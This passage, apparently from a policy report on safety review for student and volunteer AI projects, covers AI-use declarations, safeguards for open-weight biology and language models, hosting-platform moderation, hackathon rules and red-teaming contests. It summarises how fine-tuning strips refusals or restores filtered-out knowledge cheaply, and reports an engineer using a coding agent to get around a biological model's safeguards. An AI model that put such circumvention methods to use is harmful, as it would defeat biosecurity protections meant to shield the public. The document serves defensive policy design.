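The students should also keep the agent's own log, because the page contains only their summary. The Frontier Model Forum notes that signs of trouble may be spread across an agent's commands, code and data and may not show up in any single prompt. Nobody needs to read the whole log each week, but the supervisor could pick one day at random and compare what the agent did with what the declaration allows. In its *Templates for declaring the use of generative artificial intelligence*, the University of Geneva asks teachers to keep the required detail practical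 to avoid too much extra work, which is good advice here too.

For iGEM, the declaration would add a manageable amount of work. Suppose a reader needs five minutes for each of 430 pages, and one team in five needs a further half-hour review:

430 × 5 minutes + 86 × 30 minutes = 4,730 minutes, or about 79 hours

If half the teams triggered a review, the reviews would take about 143 hours in total, as much as one round of safety forms. In that case the triggers would probably be too broad, as the first definition of a gene drive was. iGEM could narrow them after a season.

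Teams can leave things out of the declaration, as they can with iGEM's other forms. Students may also hide their use of AI if they think judges will give them less credit for it. iGEM could make this less likely by telling judges not to mark teams down for what they declare, and by letting teams correct a declaration without penalty until the website closes. To test whether the page works, iGEM could give reviewers some invented declarations with hidden problems, such as an agent that can spend money, and count how many of the problems they catch.

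## Safety review before releasing open-weight models

Once a group publishes an AI model's weights (its trained parameters) for download, nobody can withdraw all the copies, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes, quoting the International AI Safety Report. The developer also cannot see what people do with the copies. By contrast, a student team that learns its bacteria are riskier than it thought can end the problem by sterilising them, as long as none have left the laboratory.

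Review has to come before release, and part of it has to come before training, because the training data largely determines what a model knows and a group that has spent its computing budget will not want to start again. Reviewers have to consider both the model itself and what other people could turn it into, perhaps with methods that don't exist yet, because anyone can modify published weights.

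### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Most developers teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but this works badly for open-weight models. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of a set of prompts on dangerous biology. Refusals are also easy to remove by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. The dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can be enough to bring it out.

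*Deep Ignorance* tested whether it works better never to teach a model hazardous knowledge. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as an online group of volunteers. The researchers built a two-stage filter. The first stage flags documents that contain at least two technical terms from a list, and the rest, about 92 per cent, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small AI model reads the flagged documents and removes those that resemble hazardous texts. The researchers also trained a model on data filtered by the first stage alone, which removed every flagged document, including harmless ones. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 AI chips, and the second stage used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

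The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They did much worse than an unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help with weapons, but equally well on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

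The filter has two known weaknesses. First, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a web search. Adding a second safeguard, which scrambles how the model processes harmful material, helped, but no version withstood fine-tuning and search together. Second, overcoming the filter's resistance to fine-tuning costs less than $100 in computing, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

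O'Brien and colleagues had expected the text for fine-tuning to be the harder part to get. The harmless stand-in texts they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous texts would probably take more expertise to write. This argument is reasonable for language models but weaker for biology models, because these learn from genetic and protein sequences, and public databases contain sequences from many viruses.

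The best-known case is Evo 2, a genome model that a user retrained on viral data soon after its release. Its developers had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It is hard to tell how much ability the user restored, since there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with.

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the protein model ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test was predicting how mutations change a protein. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. The filter therefore worked as intended, and worked better in larger models. But one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and for some others there was almost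 none.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the data they had removed. This restored the lost performance at every model size, for at most about $80 of chip time. Filtering a biology model's training data will still stop people who use the model unmodified, as most people do, but a developer should not rely on it against anyone who can fine-tune a model. That group is probably growing, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may help users restore filtered-out abilities.

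### Testing what others could make of the model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and trained a separate version for hacking.

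OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company wanted to answer. One was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's term for the level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other was whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open models.

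The altered model scored slightly higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High level, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In outside tests by SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading Chinese open-weight model with a browser. An internal OpenAI advisory group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High, and the company released it.

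This is a far better test than asking the published model dangerous questions and counting refusals, which is what developers had mostly done before. The comparison with other open models is also cautious. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they underestimated how dangerous the alternatives already were and overstated how much danger gpt-oss added.

Comparing each release with what is already available lets small increases add up. If every developer may publish a model that scores up to three points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level prevents this, provided the tests can show when a model has reached it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models quickly reach top scores on the public tests, and that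 it is hard to know what such scores mean for real attacks. Another limitation is that OpenAI made the final decision about its own product.

O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove every document on a subject, warn that removing only some may not be enough. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology texts in the training data by about half, but a comparison with a similar model suggested that this made no substantial difference. Halving the number of documents on a subject still leaves the model plenty to learn from.

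### Gates, model cards and licences

Developers can also release a model in stages. They might publish their results first, then let people use the model through a website, and publish the weights only if nothing worrying happens. Only the last step is irreversible. But somebody has to pay for the website every month, which is difficult for a group without an income.

An easier option is a gated release, which requires people to request access before downloading the weights. On Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models, the default setting for a gated group of models admits anyone who agrees to share their contact details, according to the site's *Hub documentation*. Developers who want to decide on each request have to switch to manual review. Even then, an approved user can repost the weights. In the forum discussion *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone advises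 a user waiting for access to some of Meta's models to look for an ungated copy.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users for riskier tools. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) would make research institutions accountable for the people who use such tools. This suits universities, but a volunteer group may not belong to any institution. Some researchers are developing a training method that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model. A developer could remove that part from the public version and give the full version only to approved users.

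Most developers publish a model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how they trained it and where it fails. A model card doesn't prevent misuse, but outside reviewers have little to go on without one. Reviewers also need the card to be detailed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

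Licences with use limits let anyone have a model if they agree not to use it for certain purposes. Hugging Face encourages one family of these, the Open Responsible AI Licenses, and the language model BLOOM was released under one. Like Biohub's acceptable use policy, such licences rely on users' promises, but they also give a hosting site a reason to remove copies that violate them. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call this use of licences creative but doubt that it can last.

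| Safeguard | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Leaves the published model without certain knowledge | Fine-tuning restores the knowledge, and a search can supply it |
| Worst-case testing | Shows what a skilled attacker could achieve today | Costs a lot, and the result goes out of date |
| Gated release | Gives the developer a list of users and a chance to say no | One user reposts the weights |
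| Model card | Tells users and reviewers about limits and risks | Developers leave out the details, or nobody reads it |
| Licence with use limits | Tells users what is unacceptable | Wrongdoers ignore it |

### How many biology models have any safeguard

Very few developers of biological AI models report assessing risks before release, though some may do so without documenting it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all of them released since September 2024. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5 per cent of them. Only 3.2 per cent, or about 38 models, had any documented safeguard, and more than half of those were general-purpose frontier models. Among models built specifically for biology, the share with a documented safeguard was 1.4 per cent.

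These figures come from an AI model's search of published papers, though Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard it reported. A developer who considered the risks and found none may not have written about it. Many of the models also need no safeguard, because they do things like predicting whether a small molecule will stick to a protein. The survey therefore shows that outsiders usually can't tell which developers were careful, not that 97 per cent of them were careless. Developers could fix this by adding a sentence to each paper saying whether they had considered the risks.

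The survey also suggests that a little review would do the most good on popular base models, because what their developers include or leave out affects many later projects. About one model in five is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and 58 of them build on ESM-2.

### Hosting platforms as a checkpoint

Universities produce most of the biology models in Epoch AI's survey, and no single committee sees them all. But many developers upload their models to the same few websites, so a hosting site is the nearest equivalent of a DNA supplier's checkpoint.

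In June 2022, Hugging Face had to decide what to do about GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss AI researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned a free language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the online forum 4chan. He let it post there more than 30,000 times without telling users, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale write that the company had no content policy for such a case.

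Much of the argument took place publicly in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that the user KCramer opened on the model's page. A doctor who worked on safety research suggested treating the model like sensitive medical data, which researchers can access only after they register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Kilcher replied by asking for a concrete example of harm that his model made possible and other free models did not. OpenAI later applied much the same test to gpt-oss.

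Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment on 4chan inappropriate but at first kept the model online because he thought researchers could learn from it. He required that the page carry clear warnings and no longer let visitors try the model with one click. Users pointed out that people had already downloaded it over a thousand times. The company then rushed out its new gating feature and later blocked access completely, but by then a user had put a copy on the Internet Archive. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning what Kilcher had done (The Gradient, 2022), but neither the statement nor the block could bring back the copies.

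A copy was always likely. Suppose that only one downloader in 1,000 is willing to repost a model that its host has removed. After 1,000 downloads, the chance that at least one of them will do it is:

1 − 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times = 0.63, or 63 per cent

Hugging Face has since written the rules it lacked. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for reporting models. If users flag a model as high-risk, the company can make it less visible, ask the developer to gate it or make it private, or disable access. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) adds consent as a core value. The *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, among other things. It also says the company may act against other content as AI develops, and Hugging Face would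 probably need this clause to act against a dangerous biology model that breaks no law.

Most of these measures start with a complaint, so they take effect after people have begun downloading. One exception is a duty to reduce certain risks before uploading, but it concerns child abuse and terrorist material and seems to apply only to users in Australia. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, the platform also has models scanned for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. Hosts can therefore check uploads automatically when they know what to look for.

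Enforcement is patchy even where the rules are clear. Hugging Face bans sexual images of people who have not consented. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics tested the models behind the site's most prominent image-editing apps with a single plain request to undress a person, and seven of the nine complied. Only 3 per cent of the apps it audited showed any sign of checking their output. The group later built a prototype that finds such apps automatically, which suggests that Hugging Face could do so too. A test for dangerous biology would be harder to build, because no one can recognise a hazardous protein just by looking at it.

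Other hosts weaken a ban further, because users can move banned models to them. When Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under bland names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them. Hosts could share the digital fingerprints of models they have removed, much as DNA suppliers warn each other about worrying customers. This would catch exact copies, but not files that had been slightly changed.

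A platform that hosts models can make a dangerous one harder to find and slower to spread, but it cannot undo a release. It might help most by asking developers a few questions when they upload a model, such as whether a biology model was trained on pathogen data and who outside the group has reviewed it. Careless developers would then have to stop and think, and the platform could use the answers to decide which uploads to review first.

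### The dispute over openness

People who favour open release argue first that without it, a few rich companies would decide who may use the best tools. In its ethics newsletter, Hugging Face describes open development as a way to decentralise power so that many people can work on AI that suits their needs and values. The International AI Safety Report makes the related point that open weights give researchers around the world models that most of them could never afford to build.

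Openness also allows scrutiny. Maiwald and colleagues could measure the limits of filtering because ESM-2's design was public, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study them. Outsiders can rarely do comparable work on a closed model, where they have to ask the company for access or trust its account.

The first reason for restraint is that nobody can reverse a release. NTI says managed access makes misuse less likely and lets a developer see how people use a tool. The Center for Health Security (2024) asked the US government for policies on sharing the weights of biology models with worrying capabilities. Maiwald and colleagues fear that, without better safeguards, open models will keep spreading dangerous abilities a few months after closed models acquire them. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months, and SecureBio has since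 estimated about four. These estimates may rest on different methods, but if the lag is this short, a company that restricts its own model gains little time.

Supporters of openness can use the same reasoning to argue for release. They may say that withholding a model achieves little and deprives honest users if a similar one will be public in four months anyway. This is often true of a single release, but the argument is less convincing when every developer uses it, because each then justifies its own release by pointing to the others.

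The two sides agree more than they appear to. Hugging Face rejects an "all-or-nothing" view of open release. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a proposal to restrict some biological data. Its supporters want most data to stay open and would restrict only a narrow band, such as data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how well it evades the immune system. Most of the disagreement is about who decides what to restrict and how much evidence of danger they should need.

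For the great majority of biology models, openness seems better because the benefits are clear and nobody has described a serious way to misuse them. For the few that learn from data in that narrow band, restraint is the better default because a release cannot be undone. A group that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, although people who could have used it lose out in the meantime.

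### Six volunteers and a protein model

Suppose six volunteers who met online want to help make washing powder that works at lower temperatures. They plan to fine-tune a free protein model to predict which mutations keep an enzyme active in cold water. They have collected 50,000 published measurements, including 4,000 from viral proteins, and they want to release the weights, the code and the data.

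The group works through six questions. The first two come before training, when a change costs almost nothing.

| Question | Who outside the group answers | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What will the model do that free models cannot, and for whom? | A researcher who works on enzymes | The new ability concerns how pathogens spread, cause disease or evade immunity |
| 2. What did the base model learn from, and what are we adding? | A virologist or a university biosafety officer | Pathogen data that the task does not need, until the group removes them |
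| 3. Is the trained model better than free models at anything hazardous? | A tester who chooses the tests and reports the results privately | A clear improvement on a task related to pathogens |
| 4. Would we still publish if someone removed every safeguard? | A researcher in AI security | The answer is no |
| 5. Do users need the weights? | Two or three likely users | A list of predictions or a website would serve them as well |
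| 6. Has everyone's objection had an answer? | A reviewer with the right to say no | A refusal, or a serious question that is still open |

The enzyme researcher is enthusiastic, but the biosafety officer asks why a model for washing powder needs viral proteins. They were included only because they were in the database, so the volunteers remove them. The ESM-2 experiments suggest that this will hardly affect predictions for other proteins.

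After training, the tester finds that the new model is no better on viral proteins than the group's base model. OpenAI's approach to the fourth question would be far too expensive, and six amateurs should not try to build a dangerous model as a test. They can instead assume that any filter will fail, since restoring what it removed may cost less than $100. In this case there is little to restore. Anyone can download the base model, which already contains knowledge of viral proteins, so the group's model gives an attacker nothing new.

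The model's likely users say they want to fine-tune it for their own enzymes, which requires the weights. The final reviewer agrees to the release, and the group writes a model card that covers the viral data it removed, the tests and the reviewers' doubts.

If one member proposed adding measurements of how mutations help a virus escape antibodies, to raise the model's score on a popular benchmark, the answer to the first question would change and the group would have to restart the review. Vaccine researchers might well want such a model, but six volunteers have no way of checking who else is asking for it. They should publish the enzyme model alone and offer the other idea to an institution that can manage access.

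Finding outside reviewers may be the hardest part, because these groups do not seem to have anything like iGEM's Safety and Security Committee. Biosafety officers may never have reviewed an AI model, and many AI researchers know little about pathogens. SecureBio has given several frontier developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out, and it or a similar organisation could offer small groups a simpler service. Most projects would need only an hour or two of its time, because the first two questions would be enough to reach a decision.

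The volunteers also need to prevent one of their own members from publishing early. If each of the six has a 5 per cent chance of uploading the model despite an unresolved objection, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95 multiplied by itself 6 times = 0.26, or 26 per cent

Student groups can lower the risk of releasing an unsafe model by keeping the final weights in a single account that takes two people to open. They should also wait two weeks between the reviewer's approval and the upload. The group can still cancel the release if someone has doubts during those two weeks, but once the weights are uploaded, it can only delete the page and warn the host.

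## Safety rules for hackathons and other student contests

A two-week wait before publication suits volunteers without a deadline, but a hackathon is over in two days. Organisers who want a safety review have to do it within hours, or do parts of it before or after the event.

People can do something dangerous in two days. *Five Things* (2026) reports that over one weekend in March 2026, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to get around the safeguards of a biological AI model.

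Organisers have some power over teams because they control entry, prizes, computing credits and publicity. Many already attach conditions to prizes. WeMakeDevs' *FutureStack GenAI hackathon*, for example, offered cash only to teams that used a sponsor's technology, and an organiser could just as easily require a safety declaration. Computing credits probably give organisers the least power, because some projects cost little to run. Dalal, Kasarla and Laino (2026) report in *Biorisk-gym* that they spent $15 on a hackathon project that tested three AI models.

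A weekend hackathon can use a smaller version of much of iGEM's review. A list of permitted topics can replace the White List, a phone call to a reviewer can replace the check-in, and a short declaration can replace the safety form. But a hackathon has no time for a slow investigation like the one into the *Salmonella* request, for which iGEM's reviewers searched the literature and wrote to export officials. If a project needs that kind of investigation, the organiser has to refuse it, or let the team continue and decide later what it may publish.

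### Approval before the experiment

The International Science and Engineering Fair (ISEF) is the final of a large network of science fairs for high school students. Under Society for Science's *International Rules for Pre-College Science Research* (2026), a committee must approve any project with human participants, vertebrate animals, tissue or potentially hazardous microorganisms before the experiment begins. Students who change their plans need new approval before they continue. A committee checks the paperwork again after the experiment, and students who break the rules can lose their place and their awards.

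ISEF also bans students from growing bacteria at home, even harmless ones, while projects on fermentation with ordinary baker's yeast need a risk assessment but no prior approval. ISEF is more permissive than iGEM on gene drives, which it allows if the student works at a regulated research institution whose biosafety committee has agreed. This rule relies heavily on the local committee, and in the Minnesota case the university's biosafety office did not know about the project.

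One affiliated fair, in California's Santa Clara Valley, helps students work out whether they need approval. SCVSEFA's *Do I need SRC pre-approval before I can begin my project?* (2026) is a one-page chart of yes-or-no questions about things like drones, lasers and prescription drugs. Students who answer yes to any of them must apply by 13 November 2026. Everyone else has until 8 January 2027, so reviewers get the difficult projects eight weeks earlier. A hackathon could copy the chart, but it would need faster decisions than the committees give, since they have two weeks to deal with a request under ProjectBoard's *SRC-IRB Operational Guidelines*.

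Two of ISEF's rules would affect many AI projects. Students who test an app on other people are doing research on human participants, so they need approval first. They also may not put a diagnostic app on a public website or app store without the appropriate approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. A hackathon team that built a chatbot for anxious students and tested it on other attendees without approval would break the first rule, and probably wouldn't know it existed.

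SCVSEFA lists growing bacteria at home and testing apps on users among its frequent rule violations. The list is evidence that the fair notices some breaches. It also suggests that some students are unaware of even a clear ban, and that young programmers often don't think of user testing as research on people. The number of breaches the committees miss is unknown.

iDEC is a much smaller contest in directed evolution, a method in which researchers make many variants of a gene or organism, keep the best ones and repeat. It had 15 teams in 2022, according to iDEC (2023). iDEC's *Ethics, Biosafety and Biosecurity* requires every team to submit a responsible research form before it starts laboratory work, and by 1 July at the latest. The form covers laboratory safety, possible misuse and ethics. Teams must list all their genes, as well as any host organisms that are not on iDEC's white list.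 A commission reviews the forms and any later additions, and iDEC can disqualify teams that ignore its policies.

But iDEC only recommends that teams wait for the commission's approval. A team could start its experiment the same day it files its form, which ISEF would not allow. iDEC partly makes up for this by banning gene drives and animal testing outright, whereas iGEM considers exceptions. Outright bans suit a small contest with few experts.

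### Weekend research on hazardous subjects

Kamil's *AIxBio Hackathon* reports that Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, has run more than 55 hackathons with over 7,000 participants. In April 2026 it held one on AI and biosecurity with two partners. This was a hard test of safety rules for a weekend contest, because the subject was hazardous and participants needed no experience in it. CyberBio26's *Program* (2026) reports more than 550 sign-ups and 85 projects for the event.

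According to *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026), the event's organisers rejected proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, and scheduled a session on how to disclose sensitive findings. They also planned to review every submission for hazardous information before publishing it, and to withhold code or data that would make misuse easier. This account dates from before the event, so it is evidence of what the organisers intended, but not of how many projects they held back.

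At least one team entered a contest without releasing the risky part of its work. Dalal and colleagues, three students from the University of Texas at Austin, built a tool that tests whether AI models would help someone plan a biological attack. They published their scores but shared the code, test materials and conversations only with Apart. They were unusually aware of the danger, though, and devoted several pages of their report to it.

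Outside experts can also steer teams towards safer projects. Days before the event, a developer of DNA screening software published *Ideas for AI x Bio hackathon projects*, a list of tools the field needed. The developer advised against designing ways to disguise dangerous sequences, because a team could easily spend the whole weekend on this and create more risk than it removed, and said that anyone who did so anyway should tell a group of screening specialists before going public. Organisers have good reason to book experts in advance, since this developer was on holiday during the hackathon.

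Projects can be risky even when the organisers choose safe tracks. One of the three overall winners worked on both AI-designed proteins that could get past screening and a defence against them. The team may have handled this responsibly, but the organisers could only find out by looking at the project.

The judges scored novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, so a team gained nothing directly from being careful. By contrast, the University of Sydney's *Details, Terms & Conditions of Competition* (2026) includes "do no harm" among the judging criteria for a humanitarian hackathon. But when safety is just one of the scores, a brilliant but dangerous project can make up the lost points elsewhere, so it seems better to make safety a condition of taking part.

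### Inviting the public to attack AI models

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Participants in a red-teaming contest are supposed to produce the harmful results that rules in other contests are meant to prevent, so the organisers have to control what participants attack and where the results go.

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make language models from eight companies misbehave. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants in total.

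The organisers wrote the tasks beforehand and supplied the platform everyone used, so participants could not pick a more dangerous target. One task was to get a model to claim a qualification it did not have, such as being a licensed therapist. The organisers then gave the data to the AI companies and published their own report the following year, so the companies could start fixing problems before outsiders read about them. They also hoped to open the data to approved researchers later, according to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). But nothing prevented participants from remembering a successful prompt and using it at home.

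The event exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards, as CyberScoop reported, so it worked as a test. It is harder to know whether its precautions prevented any misuse. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event's 2024 successor as "less flashy and more procedural" and as an attempt to simulate a realistic evaluation of a model.

Some security contests give participants more freedom and rely on confidentiality instead. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes live hacking events, where people look for flaws of any kind and report them immediately to the manufacturer. At one such event for medical devices, participants could blog about a flaw only after the manufacturer had fixed it.

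The rules of XContentRED (2026), a five-day security hackathon, embargo all findings and limit attacks to a list of permitted systems. Attacking any other system leads to disqualification, "even accidentally without immediate report", so a participant who makes a mistake and reports it at once can apparently stay in the contest. This rule is an example of just culture, and it is worth copying because organisers cannot see what 40 teams are doing on their laptops.

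### How conduct codes spread

Hackathon organisers have widely adopted one kind of safety rule, the code of conduct against harassment. An early version came from the payments company Braintree, which ran a series of hackathons. A participant asked one of the organisers whether the events had a code. He first thought they didn't need one because they had never had any issues, then realised that people might not have reported them. Braintree's *The Hack Code of Conduct* recounts that he looked for an existing code for hackathons, found none and wrote his own in 2014.

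More than 50 organisers made their own versions of Braintree's code of conduct within about a year. Braintree had made this easy with a web tool for adapting the text and naming a contact. It also gave up its copyright so that other events could reuse the text freely, as the NDN Hackathon's *Code of Conduct* does.

Major League Hacking (MLH), a network that advises more than 250 student hackathons a year, then made such a code compulsory for its official member events. To qualify, a hackathon must adopt and enforce MLH's code, have every organiser sign it and give participants a clear way to report incidents. MLH can set these conditions because organisers want its support, much as NIH sets conditions on its grants.

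The codes spread, but it is less certain that they reduced harassment. Braintree's organiser concedes that a code alone is not always enough, because people must also feel safe reporting a violation. *How Trans-Inclusive are Hackathons?* (2020) recommends that staff also repeat the code aloud during the event to remind everyone, including mentors and staff, to respect each other.

Rules on hazardous projects are less developed. Snowflake (2026) makes entrants promise that their work contains no viruses or other harmful code, and reserves the right to remove entries. Code Institute's *Hackathon Code of Conduct* bans harmful material and lists disqualification as a possible penalty. Engineering for Change's *E4C AI Pilot Hackathon Official Rules* (2026) goes further by requiring teams to follow a responsible AI policy that includes human oversight. Such rules give organisers grounds to act,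 but only after someone notices a problem.

The difference probably exists mainly because a victim of harassment is in the room and can complain. A tool that helps a fraudster next month harms a stranger who has never heard of the hackathon. Cheating also has victims in the room, the other teams, and organisers do check for it. According to MLH's *Event Membership*, MLH helps them investigate suspicious projects. So organisers can check projects at a hackathon when people care enough about the result.

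Safety rules that suit every event are also harder to write than harassment rules. Much the same harassment policy works for a biology hackathon and a banking hackathon, but their safety hazards differ, and some take an expert to recognise. Many organisers may also be right that they have little to worry about, since a team that builds a recipe app needs no safety review. MLH could still do for hazardous projects what Braintree did for harassment, by offering a free template, with separate pages for biology, computer security and health so that organisers use only the ones they need.

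### A timetable for 40 teams

The timetable below is for a 40-team AI hackathon that runs from Friday evening to Sunday evening. It assumes that reviewers flag 4 teams, 10 teams change their project during the weekend, and 2 produce something the reviewers do not want to publish immediately.

| When | What happens | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Organisers publish the permitted topics, the bans and a contact for questions | Not counted |
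| Friday, at the start | Each team files a short declaration, and reviewers spend 3 minutes on each | 2 hours |
| Later on Friday | Reviewers talk to the 4 flagged teams for 15 minutes each | 1 hour |
| Until Sunday afternoon | A reviewer is always on call, and the 10 teams with new projects file again | 30 minutes |
| Sunday, before the demos | Reviewers compare each project with its declaration for 3 minutes | 2 hours |
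| The following week | Reviewers spend an hour on each of the 2 projects they held back | 2 hours |

The work on Friday comes to:

40 × 3 minutes + 4 × 15 minutes = 180 minutes, or 3 hours

Two reviewers could finish this in an hour and a half. Teams with a permitted topic can start immediately, so only the flagged teams have to wait. If reviewers flagged 12 teams instead of 4, Friday's work would take 5 hours, and the last team might not get an answer until late in the evening. This is another reason to have a good list of permitted topics.

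Together, the steps take seven and a half hours, which is little compared with judging. Apart's April event produced more than 220 expert reviews, which would have taken over 73 hours at 20 minutes each.

The list of bans can be short. Teams may not test their product on people outside the team, attack systems that the organisers did not provide, or design anything based on a pathogen or toxin. An event on biosecurity would need a more detailed list. The declaration can be a shorter version of the AI declaration for student teams. It should state what the team wants to build, what its AI agents may do without asking, who outside the team could be affected and what the team will publish.

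Most of the 15-minute conversations should end with a safer version of the same idea. A reviewer could tell the team building the chatbot for anxious students to test it on invented conversations. A team that wants to show how easy it is to break into a hospital's website can build a copy and attack that.

Being on call requires patience, though it takes few working hours. Six people could cover the 48 hours in eight-hour shifts. MLH's *Safety and Code of Conduct* already calls for at least one event lead to be present, reachable and alert throughout, and for a plan to pause or end the event in an emergency. The reviewer on call needs similar authority to pause or end a single project at any hour.

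A reviewer with three minutes per team on Sunday can't read the code, but can check whether the project is still the one the team declared and whether it does anything on the banned list. When in doubt, the reviewer should let the team present to the judges in private and hold back the code. A week's delay does the team little harm and gives the reviewers time to find an expert. This only helps when the danger comes from publication. The reviewer has to say no on Friday if an agent could email strangers or spend money during the weekend.

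If Sunday is too crowded, organisers can hold the demos later. At an earlier Apart hackathon, described in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, teams submitted by 4 a.m. on Monday and presented on Wednesday afternoon, Central European time. That schedule leaves 61 hours for judging and a safety check.

### Late changes, sponsors and automatic publication

Teams often discover on Saturday night that their idea does not work. With 20 hours left, they switch to another and are unlikely to think of filing a new declaration. The check on Sunday will probably reveal the switch, but by then the team may already have experimented on other participants. Organisers should therefore not penalise teams for reporting a late change, but should disqualify from prizes any team that hides one. They can also message every team on Saturday evening to ask whether its project has changed.

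Sponsors can be a bigger problem because they pay for the prizes and may want a dramatic demo, such as an AI model that breaks into something live on stage. At Apart's April event, sponsors also provided mentors and judges. This brings in expertise, but a volunteer reviewer may find it hard to stop a demo that the main sponsor loves. The organiser should put the reviewer's right to stop a demo into the sponsorship agreement, before anyone has seen a project. The reviewer should not work for a sponsor or score the projects.

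Finally, many hackathons make code public before anyone can check it. ACM UTSA's *Submitting to DevPost* tells student teams to make their code public when they submit it. HACC, a contest run by the state of Hawaii, disqualifies code without an open-source licence. ESCAP's *Global Hackathon using AI for Digital Trade Regulatory Analysis 2026 Applicant Agreement* (2026) goes further, letting the organisers of this United Nations hackathon publish any submission, including models and data. These rules exist for good reasons, such as letting others build on the work and making cheating easier to spot. But a team with a hazardous result has to choose between publishing it and leaving the contest.

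A small change to the rules solves most of this. APHRC's *Hackathon Participant Agreement* also requires open-source code, but gives teams until seven days after the final judging to publish it. If teams share their code only with the judges until that deadline, the reviewers have a week to look at the few projects that worry them. The organiser would need to let a team keep its prize if the reviewers hold back its code.

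## Review in academic AI laboratories

University laboratories have months for checks that a hackathon must fit into a weekend. Their institutions also have review committees, but these protect research participants or control dangerous organisms, and most AI research involves neither.

### What the existing committees leave out

A student who trains a language model on public text, or a protein model on a public database, usually has nothing to submit to a biosafety committee or ethics board.

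Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that ethics boards like Stanford's treat research on an algorithm as outside their remit. Even when a project has participants, under American rules the board is supposed to ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" from the study. For example, a board can ask whether volunteers have agreed to test a face-recognition system, but it can't consider how a police state might use the system.

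There are good reasons for this limit. A board that could stop a study because of how others might someday use its results would have great power over what scientists may investigate, and few boards have members who can predict such uses. But the limit also means that often nobody at the university is responsible for asking how the results might be used.

### The policy of July 2026

The newest American rules on dangerous biology also do not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use it to design new biological agents. The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or infect new hosts, if this could seriously harm society. Research that might have such a result first needs a review by an independent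 national body.

There are two exceptions:

- The work involves an "entity of concern". This means research in a country on a government list, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person.
- A proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed, or to modify an organism accordingly, and the result would or might count as dangerous under the policy.

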